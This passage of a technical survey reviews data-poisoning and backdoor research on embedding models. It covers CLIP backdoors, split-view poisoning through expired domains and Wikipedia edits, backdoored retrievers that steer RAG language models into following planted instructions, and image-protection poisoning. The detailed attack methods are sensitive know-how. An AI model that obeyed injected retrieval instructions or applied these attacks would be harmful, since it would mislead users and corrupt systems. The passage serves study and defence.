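A thousand images are 0.00025% of LAION-400M (the paper's appendix misprints this as 0.000025%). The poisoning rate is 2.5 times that of the three-pair attack, and the number of poisoned pairs is more than 300 times as large. The result shows that targeted poisoning can work at this scale, but six successes in ten tries are compatible with a true success rate from about 26% to 88%, and all ten tries came from a single training run. The test did not include a backdoor with a trigger.

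### Expired domains and timed edits

The attacker in the LAION test controls the images but not the captions, because LAION-400M contains the captions themselves but only the web addresses of the images. Everyone who uses the dataset downloads the images again from the original sites. When a site's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and put different images at the old addresses. Carlini and colleagues call this split-view poisoning, because people who download the dataset later get different images from the people who compiled it. LAION's makers filtered the pairs with an existing CLIP model, but that filter didn't check images replaced afterward.

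At 2023 prices, an attacker could control at least 0.01% of each dataset studied for $60 a year. In LAION-400M, that is about 40,000 images, or forty times the number used against each photo in the test. Older datasets are generally more exposed because more of their domains have expired.

| Dataset | Released | Images on expired domains | Minimum share buyable for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 0.29% | 0.01% |
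| LAION-400M | 2021 | 0.71% | 0.05% |
| Conceptual Captions (3 million) | 2018 | 1.04% | 0.08% |
| VGG Face | 2015 | 3.70% | 0.17% |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 4.51% | 0.61% |
| PubFig | 2010 | 6.48% | 0.32% |

The last three are face collections that link each photo to a person's name. Someone who bought the domains could change the photos but not the names, and the photos on those domains would probably be listed under many different names. The method is therefore a poor fit for the strangers-match backdoor of Le Roux and colleagues, which put all the poisoned photos under one name.

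Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged the requests to find out whether people still download these datasets. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned, though they served no images. They found no evidence that anyone had carried out such an attack. In Conceptual Captions, only one domain had both a new owner and visibly different images, and it belonged to a domain reseller showing an advertisement. The search of LAION-400M was less conclusive because more than 170 million of its images had changed since its release and the researchers could inspect only a sample of the sites.

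A second method uses timed edits to Wikipedia, which supplies text and images to many datasets. Volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but dataset builders work from periodic snapshots. The snapshot program copies articles in a fixed order, so Carlini and colleagues could usually predict to within about 30 minutes when it would reach a given article. An edit made just before that moment stays in the snapshot even if a volunteer soon removes it from the live site. Carlini and colleagues estimate that 6.5% of such edits would have entered the English snapshot. In other languages the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. They made no edits, and their estimates don't account for the limits and bans that Wikipedia would impose on someone editing at this scale.

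After Carlini and colleagues warned them, the maintainers of six datasets, including Conceptual Captions and LAION-400M, published a SHA-256 hash for each image. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all. The researchers also added a hash check to img2dataset, the program that made about three quarters of the requests they had logged. Hashes help only if someone checks them, and although FaceScrub and PubFig already had hashes, only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset verified them.

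The check also discards a lot of data. Of the 3.3 million original images in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A strict check would discard the other 1.8 million, though probably almost all of them are harmless, because websites often resize or recompress pictures. A "perceptual" hash tolerates such changes, but an attacker can design an image to match it. No hash protects against poison that was already online when the dataset's makers collected it.

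For Wikipedia, Carlini and colleagues proposed copying articles in random order, or holding each snapshot for a day to apply volunteers' corrections. They estimate that lengthening the delay from five minutes to a day would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness.

The conference's reviewers objected that split-view poisoning works only where standard integrity checks are missing, and so reveals no new kind of weakness. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset released in the previous decade lacked these checks. Three more large datasets came out after the first version of their paper, also without hashes.

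### Patches designed for CLIP

A stronger attacker fine-tunes an existing CLIP model and publishes the result. In *BadCLIP*, Liang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OpenAI's model on 500,000 captioned images, 1,500 of which had an added patch and a caption about bananas. This 0.3% poison rate is thirty times the 0.01% that Carlini and Terzis used. At this rate, even an ordinary patch fooled the zero-shot classifier 96.3% of the time.

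Liang and colleagues wanted a backdoor that would also survive later training on clean data. Before fine-tuning, they froze the clean model and adjusted the patch's pixels to bring images with the patch close to captions about bananas and real photos of bananas, and away from unaltered photos of other things. Later training on clean banana photos is then less likely to move the triggered images elsewhere.

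With both aims, the attack worked 98.8% of the time. After the fine-tuning defence from *CleanCLIP* (2023), it still worked 89.6% of the time, compared with 17.1% for the ordinary patch. With only the caption aim, it worked 74.5% of the time after the defence, and with only the photo aim, 65.2%.

Some of this success may not come from the backdoor. A patch optimised to resemble bananas on the clean CLIP model might also fool that model, and the main results don't include the patch's success rate on it.

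The attack also helps explain why Carlini and Terzis's backdoor sometimes fooled a zero-shot classifier but not a linear one. Liang and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 50,000 clean images. The ordinary patch fooled it 0.2% of the time, while their own patch fooled it 99.1% of the time.

A possible explanation is that a false caption pulls a triggered image towards text, while a linear classifier learns from photos. Suppose embeddings have four coordinates. The captions "banana" and "dog" lie along the first and second, and the third and fourth hold features that only banana photos or only dog photos have:

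banana photo: (0.3, 0, 0.95, 0)

dog photo: (0, 0.3, 0, 0.95)

dog photo with the patch: (0.4, 0.3, 0, 0.87).

The patched photo has a cosine similarity of 0.4 with the caption "banana" and 0.3 with "dog", so a zero-shot classifier labels it a banana. But its similarity is 0.12 with the banana photo and 0.92 with the dog photo, so a classifier trained on photos will probably still label it a dog. Liang and colleagues also designed their patch to match banana photos, which would explain why it fools both classifiers. In targeted poisoning, the model can memorise one photo and move its embedding much further, which may be why both classifiers failed in that case.

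*BadCLIP++* (Liang, Jing and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger comparison and finds the same gap for many kinds of trigger. The table gives attack success on ImageNet after fine-tuning the same CLIP model.

| Attack | Trigger | Zero-shot classifier | Linear classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | ordinary patch | 97.0% | 0.2% |
| WaNet | slight warping of the image | 98.4% | 0.0% |
| INACTIVE | imperceptible change to the image | 92.4% | 0.4% |
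| SSBA | hidden pattern, different in each image | 50.3% | 0.0% |
| BadCLIP | optimised patch | 98.8% | 76.0% |
| BadCLIP++ | small pattern like a QR code | 99.99% | 87.4% |

BadCLIP's 76.0% is well below the 99.1% in the 2024 paper, although the two papers share a lead author and both tests used a linear classifier on ImageNet. The gap between the two kinds of classifier also depends on the model. When the researchers used the poisoned data on other models, the older triggers fooled linear classifiers between 15% and 57% of the time on three image–text models (ALBEF, FLAVA and UniCL), but almost never on a CLIP model with a different image encoder.

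BadCLIP++ makes the poisoned pairs less conspicuous. Its trigger is visible, but it covers only about 0.5% of the image and resembles a QR code, which people are used to seeing on posters and packaging. The attack also keeps the original caption and inserts a phrase about the target. If the target is bananas, the caption for a photo of a dog on a beach might mention the dog, the beach and some bananas, so a filter for mismatched pairs is less likely to flag it. In physical tests, the attack worked 65.0% of the time.

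*Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) describes adding the trigger only to images whose captions already name the target, so the captions stay unchanged. This is the caption version of a clean-label attack.

Liang and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for why their backdoor survives fine-tuning on clean data. Let b be the gradient of the backdoor's loss, c the gradient of the clean training loss, η the size of one training step, and κ a limit on how sharply the backdoor's loss curves. One clean step then changes the backdoor's loss by at most

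−η(b·c) + ½κη²|c|².

If the two gradients point in broadly similar directions, b·c is positive, and a small enough step on clean data lowers the backdoor's loss too. The researchers prove that b·c is not negative when the triggered images lie close enough to the target's embeddings. This falls slightly short of a guarantee, because if b·c is zero, only the second term remains, and it allows the backdoor's loss to rise. In practice, the backdoor still succeeded 99.98% of the time after the CleanCLIP defence.

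### Backdoors outside the image encoder

A second attack called BadCLIP (Bai, Gao and colleagues, 2023) leaves both encoders unchanged. It targets a customer who pays someone to adapt CLIP to a particular task by prompt learning, which replaces wording such as "a photo of a" with vectors learned from a few examples, here 16 images per category. In the attack, a small network generates these vectors separately for each image. The trigger is noise that changes each pixel by at most 4 brightness levels. It shifts the image's embedding and, through the small network, the embeddings of the category descriptions, so that the image and the target category's description move toward each other.

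Across 11 datasets, the trigger worked 99.5% of the time on the categories used in training and 99.0% on new ones. When Bai and colleagues used fixed prompts that did not depend on the image, success was 95.3% on the training categories and 2.2% on new ones. The backdoor therefore needs descriptions that shift with the image to carry over to new categories. The attack also worked 99.9% of the time on a very large version of OpenCLIP, an open reimplementation of CLIP. This result is weak evidence of how easily poisoned web data would corrupt such a model, because the attacker controls the prompt training and leaves the large encoder frozen.

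Accuracy on clean images was usually close to that of ordinary prompt learning. One exception was a dataset of pet breeds, where accuracy on new categories was 84.0%, compared with 97.7% for a similar method without a backdoor. The encoder's weights are identical to the official release, so a customer would have to inspect the prompt generator to look for the backdoor.

Both BadCLIP attacks differ from web poisoning in the access they assume. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) separates them from attacks in which the adversary can only manipulate data. Liang and colleagues point out that their 2024 attack could also work through data alone, since it uses CLIP's standard training method. The attack by Bai and colleagues can't, but it needs far fewer examples. Bai and colleagues note that Carlini and Terzis's backdoor worked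 less than 80% of the time even with 1,500 poisoned pairs.

An attacker who can only supply data can also put the trigger in the text. Carlini and Terzis confirmed that poisoning the text encoder was possible, but focused on images. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) describes a backdoor that makes any text query containing a chosen trigger retrieve images from a target category. The attacker takes unaltered images of that category, pairs them with captions typical of other categories, and adds the trigger to each caption.

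Putting the trigger in the caption reverses the roles in the original attack. The target images have many correct captions elsewhere in the data, which hold their embeddings in place, while the trigger may appear only in the poisoned pairs. Because the rest of the caption varies and does not describe the target, the trigger is the only consistent link between the text and the images. Inspecting the images alone would not reveal the attack, but comparing each image with its caption might reveal the mismatch.

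## Backdoors in search and retrieval embeddings

A dense retriever is a search program that turns a query and every stored passage into embeddings, then ranks the passages by their similarity to the query. Dense Passage Retrieval (DPR), a widely used design, has one encoder for queries and another for passages. It scores each passage by the inner product of the two embeddings, which is their cosine similarity multiplied by both their lengths.

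DPR trains with the InfoNCE loss on questions paired with passages that answer them. In a batch of 128 pairs, the other 127 passages serve as negatives for each question. Developers often add hard negatives, which share many words with the question but don't answer it. They find these with BM25, an older search method based on matching words.

The highest-ranked passages may appear as search results. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model uses them to write an answer.

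### Changing the encoder or the collection

Researchers use "poisoning" both for corrupting the encoder through its training pairs or weights and for planting passages in the collection that an unmodified encoder searches.

In *Poisoning Retrieval Corpora by Injecting Adversarial Passages*, Zhong, Huang and colleagues (2023) attacked retrieval only by planting passages. They replaced words in a short passage until its embedding scored highly against many sample questions. With Contriever, an encoder trained without labelled pairs, one planted passage reached the top 20 results for 84.2% of new questions. With a DPR encoder, at least one of 50 planted passages did so for only 18.8%. The passages read unnaturally and almost never worked on a different encoder.

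Deleting planted passages stops an attack that relies only on them, but it doesn't repair a corrupted encoder. Many retriever backdoors both plant a passage and train the encoder to rank it highly. A low "poisoning rate" for such an attack may count only the planted passages and leave out the tampering with the encoder's training.

### Grammatical errors as a trigger

Long, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Whispers in Grammars*, report a successful backdoor at a poisoning rate of 0.048%, which counts only the planted passages (10,000 among 21 million from Wikipedia). The attack also altered 20% of the training pairs, 2,000 times the rate in Carlini and Terzis's backdoor.

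The trigger is bad grammar, as in "What college do John Nash went to?" Long and colleagues put errors into some training questions and the passages that answer them, using 27 types of mistake found in essays by learners of English. Every question keeps its correct passage, so this is a clean-label attack. Training pulls questions with errors towards passages with errors, and the encoder can learn to treat errors in both as a sign of a match. The planted passages also contain errors, but can be on any topic.

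The table shows how often the backdoored retriever returned at least one planted passage.

| Question set | No errors, top 5 | Errors, top 5 | No errors, top 50 | Errors, top 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 0.5% | 18.9% | 2.3% | 46.0% |
| WebQuestions | 0.3% | 12.5% | 3.7% | 35.3% |
| CuratedTREC | 0.4% | 8.8% | 3.6% | 31.1% |
| TriviaQA | 0.8% | 41.9% | 4.7% | 73.5% |
| SQuAD | 1.5% | 52.2% | 6.1% | 74.0% |

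Fifty passages picked at random would include a planted one about 2.4% of the time, so the rates for error-free questions are not far above chance. The DPR results don't include a clean retriever tested on questions with errors, which would be a useful control. Long and colleagues ran this control with Contriever, where a planted passage reached the top five for 1.6% of questions with errors before the attack and 8.9% after it. Both the errors alone and the backdoor therefore had little effect on Contriever.

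The choice of negatives changed the results far more. These are the top-five rates on WebQuestions:

| Negatives for each question | No errors | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 127 from the batch | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| 127 from the batch, 128 hard | 0.3% | 12.5% |
| 63 from the batch, 64 hard | 0.3% | 10.3% |
| 63 from the batch (none poisoned), 64 hard | 7.2% | 50.1% |
| 128 hard | 14.5% | 59.9% |

Long and colleagues explain that poisoned pairs in the same batch push each other apart. At a poison rate of 20%, a batch of 128 pairs contains about 26 poisoned ones. An encoder that looked only for errors could narrow a poisoned question's candidates from 128 to 26, which lowers the loss from log 128 (about 4.9) to log 26 (about 3.3). If all the negatives are hard ones from clean text, only the right passage contains errors, so the same encoder could identify it and the loss would fall almost to zero. Training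 then favors learning the trigger much more strongly.

This might also explain why attack success did not rise steadily when Long and colleagues increased the poison rate from 15% to 30%, since more poisoned pairs also means more poisoned negatives. Developers can't simply drop hard negatives, because retrieval gets worse without them. The backdoored retriever found a correct passage in its top five for 59.7% of error-free questions when it trained with both kinds of negatives, but for 51.1% when it trained without hard negatives.

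Filtering passages by their probability under a language model or by the length of their embeddings failed to separate planted passages from ordinary ones. Rewriting the questions with ChatGPT worked much better, cutting the attack's top-five success rate from 6.6% to 0.1% in a smaller test. Long and colleagues consider this defense impractical because developers would have to anticipate the attack. That seems too pessimistic, since a developer can rewrite queries without knowing the trigger. They are right, though, that rewriting may change a question's meaning.

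### Backdoored text-embedding models

A trigger can also be a whole topic. Clop and Teglia (2024), in *Backdoored Retrievers for Prompt Injection Attacks on Retrieval Augmented Generation*, tried to make a public text-embedding model, GTE-large, return a document containing instructions for the language model, such as an instruction to recommend a link. They compared two attacks. One planted passages about the topic, written by ChatGPT. The other was a backdoor that needed only one planted document. They fine-tuned the query encoder on data pairing queries about the topic with that document. They froze the document encoder, so training could only move the queries towards the document.

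The table shows how often a planted document appeared. NFCorpus has 3,633 medical documents, and HotpotQA has more than 5 million on general subjects.

| Topic and collection | Planting only, first place | Planting only, top 10 | Backdoor, first place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's, NFCorpus | 63% | 95% | 100% |
| Alzheimer's, HotpotQA | 17% | 78% | 99% |
| Nutrition, NFCorpus | 14% | 37% | 97% |
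| Nutrition, HotpotQA | 6% | 33% | 98% |

The backdoor did not noticeably reduce precision on other queries. Comparing the backdoor with planting passages is somewhat unfair to planting, because Clop and Teglia, unlike Zhong and colleagues, did not optimise their passages against the encoder.

Retrievers for programming assistants have the same weakness. In *Exploring the Security Threats of Retriever Backdoors in Retrieval-Augmented Code Generation*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a retriever to associate a common word in requests, such as "file", with a particular name inside planted code. The planted code had security flaws and made up less than 0.05% of the collection. It appeared in the top five results for 51.29% of targeted requests when the attacker knew the collection's contents, and at a similar rate when the attacker didn't. Language models, including GPT-4o, then wrote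 vulnerable code in more than 40% of targeted cases.

An attacker may not need to plant documents in the collection. In *Backdoor in the Loop*, Xu, Hua and Xiao (2026) attacked an AI agent that writes a new query after reading each set of search results. The attacker supplies the retriever but cannot change the agent or the collection. Xu and colleagues fine-tuned two public encoders, E5 and Contriever, on 27,500 clean examples and 2,750 poisoned ones (9.1%). The trigger was the word "author" in a question, and the target was an existing article about Pavia Cathedral.

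On 1,000 questions from each of two sets, the article ranked first in more than 99.7% of searches with the trigger. Without the trigger, it appeared at least once for only 1.8–2.7% of questions. The agent's later queries did not stop the attack, partly because this system attaches the original question, including the trigger, to every search. The agent made about one extra search per question, but its F1 score, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, still fell by 22–30 points.

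Xu and colleagues also trained retrievers to return irrelevant passages or to favour passages that would keep the agent searching. The strongest version of the second attack increased the number of searches by 78–88%.

When a trigger is a common word, innocent users will set it off too. On 90 ordinary questions that already contained "author", the retrievers that returned irrelevant passages lowered F1 by 14–35 points. Only 8 of 1,000 questions in one TriviaQA sample contained the word, so a 15-point drop on those eight would lower the average by about 0.1 points, too little to notice in a routine test. Fine-tuning on clean data didn't remove the backdoor from E5, even when Xu and colleagues first deleted 30% of the weights.

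This attack depends on somebody downloading the encoder. *DisarmRAG* (2025) argues that developers have good reason to, since a poisoned model can still score well on public leaderboards such as MTEB. It also points out that safetensors, a file format designed to stop model files from running hidden code, does not protect against malicious weights. The attacker may not need poisoned training data, because *Conflict-Aware Retriever Editing for Knowledge Injection Attacks on LLM-Based RAG Systems* (2026) describes a way to calculate the weight changes directly.

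### Image search with binary codes

Large image collections often use hashing, which reduces each embedding to a short string of bits. The encoder's output has, say, 48 numbers, and the system keeps only their signs. It then ranks images by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two codes differ. With each bit written as +1 or −1, *BadHash* (2022) gives the distance between codes a and b as

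d = (K − a·b)/2,

where K is the number of bits. Two unrelated 48-bit codes differ in about 24 positions, so a trigger has to flip roughly half the bits to turn one image's code into another's. Small shifts that don't change a sign have no effect.

In *Backdoor Attack on Hash-based Image Retrieval via Clean-label Data Poisoning*, Gao, Bai and colleagues (2021) tried to make any query image with a small patch in the corner return pictures of a chosen class, such as yurts. They added the patch to 60 correctly labelled yurt images in a training set of about 10,000. Because an encoder can recognise a yurt without the patch, they also added faint noise that scattered these images' hash codes, as measured on a clean model. The patch was then the easiest feature the encoder could use to bring the codes back together.

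They measured success by mean average precision (MAP), which, like MAP@R, gives more credit to correct results near the top. In the attack version, images of the target class count as correct. These are the results for 48-bit codes, averaged over five target classes:

| Training data | ImageNet | Places365 | MS-COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 19.2% | 22.3% | 25.5% |
| Patch only | 54.8% | 47.6% | 34.3% |
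| Patch and scattering noise | 74.7% | 90.9% | 63.5% |

Ordinary MAP changed by at most 0.2 percentage points. Some of the attack's success does not come from poisoning, though. The clean model scored 19.2% on ImageNet, well above the roughly 1% expected by chance with 100 classes, presumably because Gao and colleagues had optimised the patch to resemble the target.

The 0.6% poison rate also understates the attack's scale. The ImageNet training set had only 100 images per class, so the 60 poisoned images made up 60% of the yurt class. In a separate comparison at this rate, the attack scored 66.8%, BadHash, another clean-label method, scored 63.1%, and an ordinary patch scored 1.3%. The ordinary patch reached 99.8% when Gao and colleagues falsified labels and poisoned 5% of the images.

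### The same person on another camera

Person re-identification searches footage from several cameras for the pedestrian in a query image. It is an open-set task, meaning that the people to be matched at test time are not in the training data. A backdoor tied to one person in the training data is therefore of little use for impersonating someone new.

In *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Dynamic Triggers against Person Re-identification*, Sun, Jiang and colleagues (2022) made the trigger depend on the target person. One network compresses a reference photo of the target into a 128-bit code, and another hides this code in an image as faint pixel changes. In the training data, they hid the codes of odd-numbered people in photos of even-numbered people and labeled those photos as the odd-numbered people. The encoder can then learn to embed a photo according to the hidden code instead of the visible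 person, and the attacker can make a code for someone who was never in the training data.

Sun, Jiang and colleagues tested the attack on Market-1501 (36,036 images of 1,501 people) and DukeMTMC-reID (36,411 images of 1,812 people). They report that it worked on both and resisted several existing defences.

They count an attack as successful if, when the query image has the trigger, other images of the same person fall outside the top K results and an image of a different person with the same trigger enters the top K. As in the strangers-match attacks on face verification, both images need the trigger, so success doesn't show that an attacker could match a target's unmodified photos in an existing archive.

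The attacker must also alter image files, since the trigger is a faint pattern of pixels. *DiffPhysBA* (2024) instead studies physical triggers, objects that a person could carry past a camera.

### What a ranked list changes

In verification, a triggered input only has to pass a fixed threshold, but to enter the top k results of a search, a planted passage must score higher than all but at most k − 1 of the other passages. The difficulty therefore depends on what else is in the collection. Clop and Teglia's planted passages on Alzheimer's took first place much less often in a large general collection than in a small medical one. The success rate of their backdoor hardly differed between the two, probably because the backdoor moved queries so close to the target document that few other documents could score higher.

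Attack success rates also rise with k, as does the rate expected by chance, so a top-50 result can't be compared with a top-5 one. Even at the same k, an attack may succeed without displacing the right answer. On TriviaQA questions with errors, Long and colleagues' retriever put a correct passage in the top five in 57.6% of searches, and a correct passage with no planted passage in 39.9%. Both kinds of passage therefore appeared together in 17.7% of searches, which is about two fifths of all the successful attacks. Recall@K would count every one of those searches as correct.

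The harm from such a partial success depends on whether a person or a language model reads the list. A person may skip a planted advertisement for skirts, but a language model may follow instructions in any passage it receives. Clop and Teglia found that models obeyed planted instructions less often when the document containing them was further down the list. The rate also varied by model, with Llama-3 following the instructions up to 91% of the time and Vicuna at most 27%.

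An attacker who wants to hide an item from the top k results has an easier task, because the item only has to drop to rank k + 1. Its embedding can still be very similar to the query's, and a verification system with a fixed threshold might accept the match.

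## Poisoning that degrades embeddings, and its use as protection

Untargeted poisoning, which makes an encoder worse at everything, suits an attacker who doesn't need to hide. Often the data's owner does the poisoning. For example, a hospital might want to share X-ray images with doctors but stop companies from training on them.

### A shortcut for matching two crops

He, Zha and Katabi (2022), in *Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks on Unsupervised Contrastive Learning*, describe the first attack of this kind on contrastive learning. The poisoner adds faint noise to the training images, changing each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, but controls neither the labels nor the training. The noise comes from solving

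minimise, over θ and δ, the average of L(x₁ + δ₁, …, x_B + δ_B; θ), with each |δᵢ| ≤ 8/255.

Here xᵢ is an image, δᵢ its noise, B the batch size, θ the weights of the poisoner's own encoder, and L a contrastive loss such as InfoNCE. The poisoner alternates between training the encoder on the noisy images and adjusting the noise.

Both steps lower the loss, to make the task so easy that the encoder learns little from it. The InfoNCE gradient with respect to a positive pair's similarity has magnitude (1 − p)/τ, where p is the pair's softmax probability and τ is the temperature. At τ = 0.1, this is 5 when p is 0.5 but only 0.1 when p is 0.99. If the encoder can match two crops by their noise, p soon approaches 1 and little gradient remains for learning about the objects in the picture.

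Measurements by He and colleagues fit this explanation. After training, two crops of a poisoned image had almost identical embeddings, while the cosine distance between two crops of a clean image could be as large as 1. The encoder's good alignment on its training data did not carry over to other images.

The noise has to survive cropping and colour changes, so the poisoner computes its gradients through these operations. Against MoCo and BYOL, the poisoner can also compute gradients through the slowly changing copy of the encoder, which normal training does not do. This lowered the victim's accuracy by a further 7 to 20 percentage points.

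The table shows the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on clean, labelled images, with every pre-training image poisoned.

| Pre-training images | Method | No noise | Random noise | Strongest poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SimCLR | 91.8% | 90.4% | 44.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | MoCo v2 | 91.8% | 90.1% | 55.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | BYOL | 92.2% | 90.7% | 56.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | SimCLR | 63.6% | 58.5% | 19.9% |
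| CIFAR-100 | MoCo v2 | 65.2% | 59.8% | 21.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | BYOL | 65.3% | 61.0% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | SimCLR | 69.3% | 67.5% | 48.2% |

These encoders are badly damaged but not useless. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is still above the 10% expected by chance, and the ImageNet-100 encoder kept more than two thirds of its accuracy.

### Almost all of the data

This attack requires poisoning most of the training data, whereas a backdoor can work with only 0.01% poisoned. He et al. varied the poison rate for SimCLR on CIFAR-10 and also trained encoders on the clean images alone.

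| Images poisoned | Accuracy, all images | Accuracy, poisoned images left out |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 44.9% | – |
| 90% | 59.1% | 70.6% |
| 80% | 72.2% | 78.6% |
| 50% | 83.7% | 85.2% |
| 20% | 88.1% | 87.9% |

Poisoning 50% of the images lowers the encoder's accuracy by 8 points, but deleting the same images would lower it by almost 7. Poisoning therefore has much the same effect as withdrawing the images, and does substantially more harm only when nearly all of them are poisoned. That may be enough for an owner who wants others to gain nothing from the data, but it does little for one person whose photos are a tiny part of a web scrape.

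### Why poisons made for labelled data fail

Researchers call images altered in this way unlearnable examples. The original method, from 2020, adds noise that lowers a classifier's loss rather than a contrastive loss, so each class gets its own simple noise pattern. A classifier trained on these images learns the patterns instead of the objects. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021) adds features that an existing classifier associates with a different class.

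In tests by He and colleagues on CIFAR-10, both methods ruined ordinary supervised classifiers, cutting their accuracy to 19.9% and 8.7%. But classifiers built on SimCLR encoders trained on the same images still reached 91.3% and 81.5%. A company whose classifier fails can therefore train an encoder without labels and add a simple classifier afterwards.

He and colleagues attribute the failure to noise that clusters by class, which doesn't help in a task that doesn't involve predicting the class. This is probably only part of the reason. Wang, Zhu and Gao (2024), in *Efficient Availability Attacks against Supervised and Contrastive Learning Simultaneously*, designed noise with labels and an ordinary classification loss, but applied the strong image distortions of contrastive learning during the design. When the noise was designed without these distortions, SimCLR reached 83.5% on the poisoned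 images. Adding only random conversion to grey lowered this to 58.7%, and adding stronger cropping and colour changes as well lowered it to 52.4%. A broad colour pattern disappears when an image turns grey, so the noise needs finer detail to survive.

Wang and colleagues used this idea to strengthen both older methods, and called the new versions AUE and AAP. Because the owner can't know how a collector will train, protection should be judged by the highest accuracy the collector can reach. The contrastive columns therefore show the highest accuracy among four contrastive methods.

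| Poison | CIFAR-10, supervised | CIFAR-10, contrastive | ImageNet-100, supervised | ImageNet-100, contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.5% | 92.3% | 77.8% | 65.8% |
| Contrastive noise, made with SimCLR | 94.5% | 79.5% | not tested | not tested |
| Contrastive noise, made with BYOL | 11.0% | 41.8% | not tested | not tested |
| AUE | 18.9% | 58.2% | 5.1% | 7.5% |
| AAP (targeted version) | 9.2% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 24.8% |

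The new methods also make the noise faster, taking under three hours for CIFAR images on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for the SimCLR noise.

The 7.5% probably overstates the damage to the encoder, because Wang and colleagues trained the final classifier on poisoned images too. With the older adversarial poison, SimCLR reached 81.5% accuracy when He and colleagues trained the classifier on clean images, but at most 48.4% in the test by Wang and colleagues. A collector with some clean labelled images might therefore recover much of the lost accuracy.

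Collectors can also repair the poisoned images. He et al. randomly deleted a quarter of the pixels in images poisoned by their own attack and estimated the missing values from the rest. This raised the accuracy of SimCLR trained on those images to between 85.6% and 88.2%.

*How Far Are We from True Unlearnability?* (Ye, Su and Qian, 2025) reports that models trained on unlearnable examples still perform well on other tasks, such as semantic segmentation, which labels each part of a picture. *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations* (2026) proposes noise designed to work against several kinds of training at once. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) extends protection to vision-language models. It also cites recent work on defeating such protection, including a study of data collectors who start from a pre-trained model.

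### Altering the photos that a recogniser stores

One person can't poison most of an encoder's training data, but may control many of the photos that a face recogniser uses as references for them. Clearview AI, for example, scraped more than three billion photos from the web to identify people. The tools Fawkes and LowKey alter photos before their owner posts them. The encoder still works correctly, but the recogniser stores the wrong embedding under the owner's name, as in the enrolment attacks described earlier.

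Shan, Wenger and colleagues (2020), in *Fawkes*, move each photo's embedding towards that of a very different-looking person. If f is an encoder, x the photo, x′ its altered version and t a photo of the other person, Fawkes solves

minimise the distance between f(x′) and f(t), with the visible change from x to x′ below a fixed limit.

In one example, photos of Gwyneth Paltrow are altered with Patrick Dempsey as the target. A recogniser trained on the altered photos associates her face with the wrong region of the embedding space, so it matches an ordinary street-camera picture of her to somebody else. Shan and colleagues reported at least 95% protection, and 100% against services from Microsoft, Amazon and Face++.

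Cherepanova, Foley and colleagues (2021), in *LowKey*, objected that the tests on commercial services used a gallery of only 50 images. Their own tool needs no target person. It solves

maximise the average of ½‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(x′)‖² + ½‖fᵢ(x) − fᵢ(b(x′))‖² over four encoders fᵢ, minus α·v(x, x′),

where b blurs the photo, v measures the visible change and α sets its weight. Using four encoders makes the change more likely to work on an unknown fifth one. The blur term makes it harder to remove by smoothing the photo.

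Cherepanova and colleagues protected 100 of the 530 people in FaceScrub. The Amazon gallery also contained a million photos of other people. The table shows how often each service recognised a protected person in a new, unaltered photo.

| Service and measure | Stored photos unaltered | Altered with Fawkes | Altered with LowKey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon, first match | 93.7% | 77.5% | 0.6% |
| Amazon, top 50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 2.4% |
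| Microsoft, first match | 90.5% | 74.2% | 0.1% |

Fawkes did almost nothing against an investigator willing to look through 50 candidates.

### The photo stays the same and the recogniser changes

Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues (2021) argue in *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* that no tool of this kind can protect people for long. Once somebody has scraped a photo, its owner can't change that copy. The recogniser's operator can keep it for years and try every new encoder on it, so the photo must fool all of them. An improved tool protects only new photos, and the operator can ignore those and keep using the old ones because a face changes slowly.

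The experiment used FaceScrub, with 20 people taking turns as the protected user. The system identified the person in each new photo by finding the nearest stored embedding. With the WebFace encoder, it misidentified protected users 55–77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else.

An operator who knows about the tools can remove this protection. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues ran the public software on photos of other people and fine-tuned WebFace to give altered and unaltered photos of the same person similar embeddings. The fine-tuned model's error rate was then no higher for protected users than for anyone else. A separate detector found altered photos with 99.8% precision and recall, so the tools may draw attention to their users.

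An operator who knows nothing about the tools can wait for an encoder that they don't work against. The original Fawkes worked only against WebFace, the encoder it was designed on. An update in April 2021 worked against several older encoders but not MagFace, which had appeared a month before. The update also didn't protect earlier photos. When half of a user's photos had the old alteration and half the new, the error rate was only 6%, even on the encoder that the update targeted.

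LowKey held up better, fooling every conventional face encoder in the study, including MagFace. It failed only against a version of CLIP that the researchers had fine-tuned on faces, which misidentified LowKey users about 16% of the time, roughly twice its normal error rate. The fine-tuned CLIP was slightly less accurate than the best face encoders, but an operator could reserve it for cases where the main encoder finds no confident match.

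These tests favoured the operator in some ways, since the photos were already cropped and aligned and only one person at a time used protection. But they assumed that users had altered every stored photo. A single unaltered photo greatly reduced the protection, because the system needs only one close match. Many people already had years of unaltered photos online.

Four of Fawkes's designers conceded much of this later that year in a survey, *SoK: Anti-Facial Recognition Technology* (Wenger, Shan and colleagues, 2021). They write that no existing tool gives lasting protection and that a recogniser that keeps adapting may eventually overcome such protection. They still see promise in altering reference photos, because the altered photos could gradually disguise a person's true features as they accumulate.

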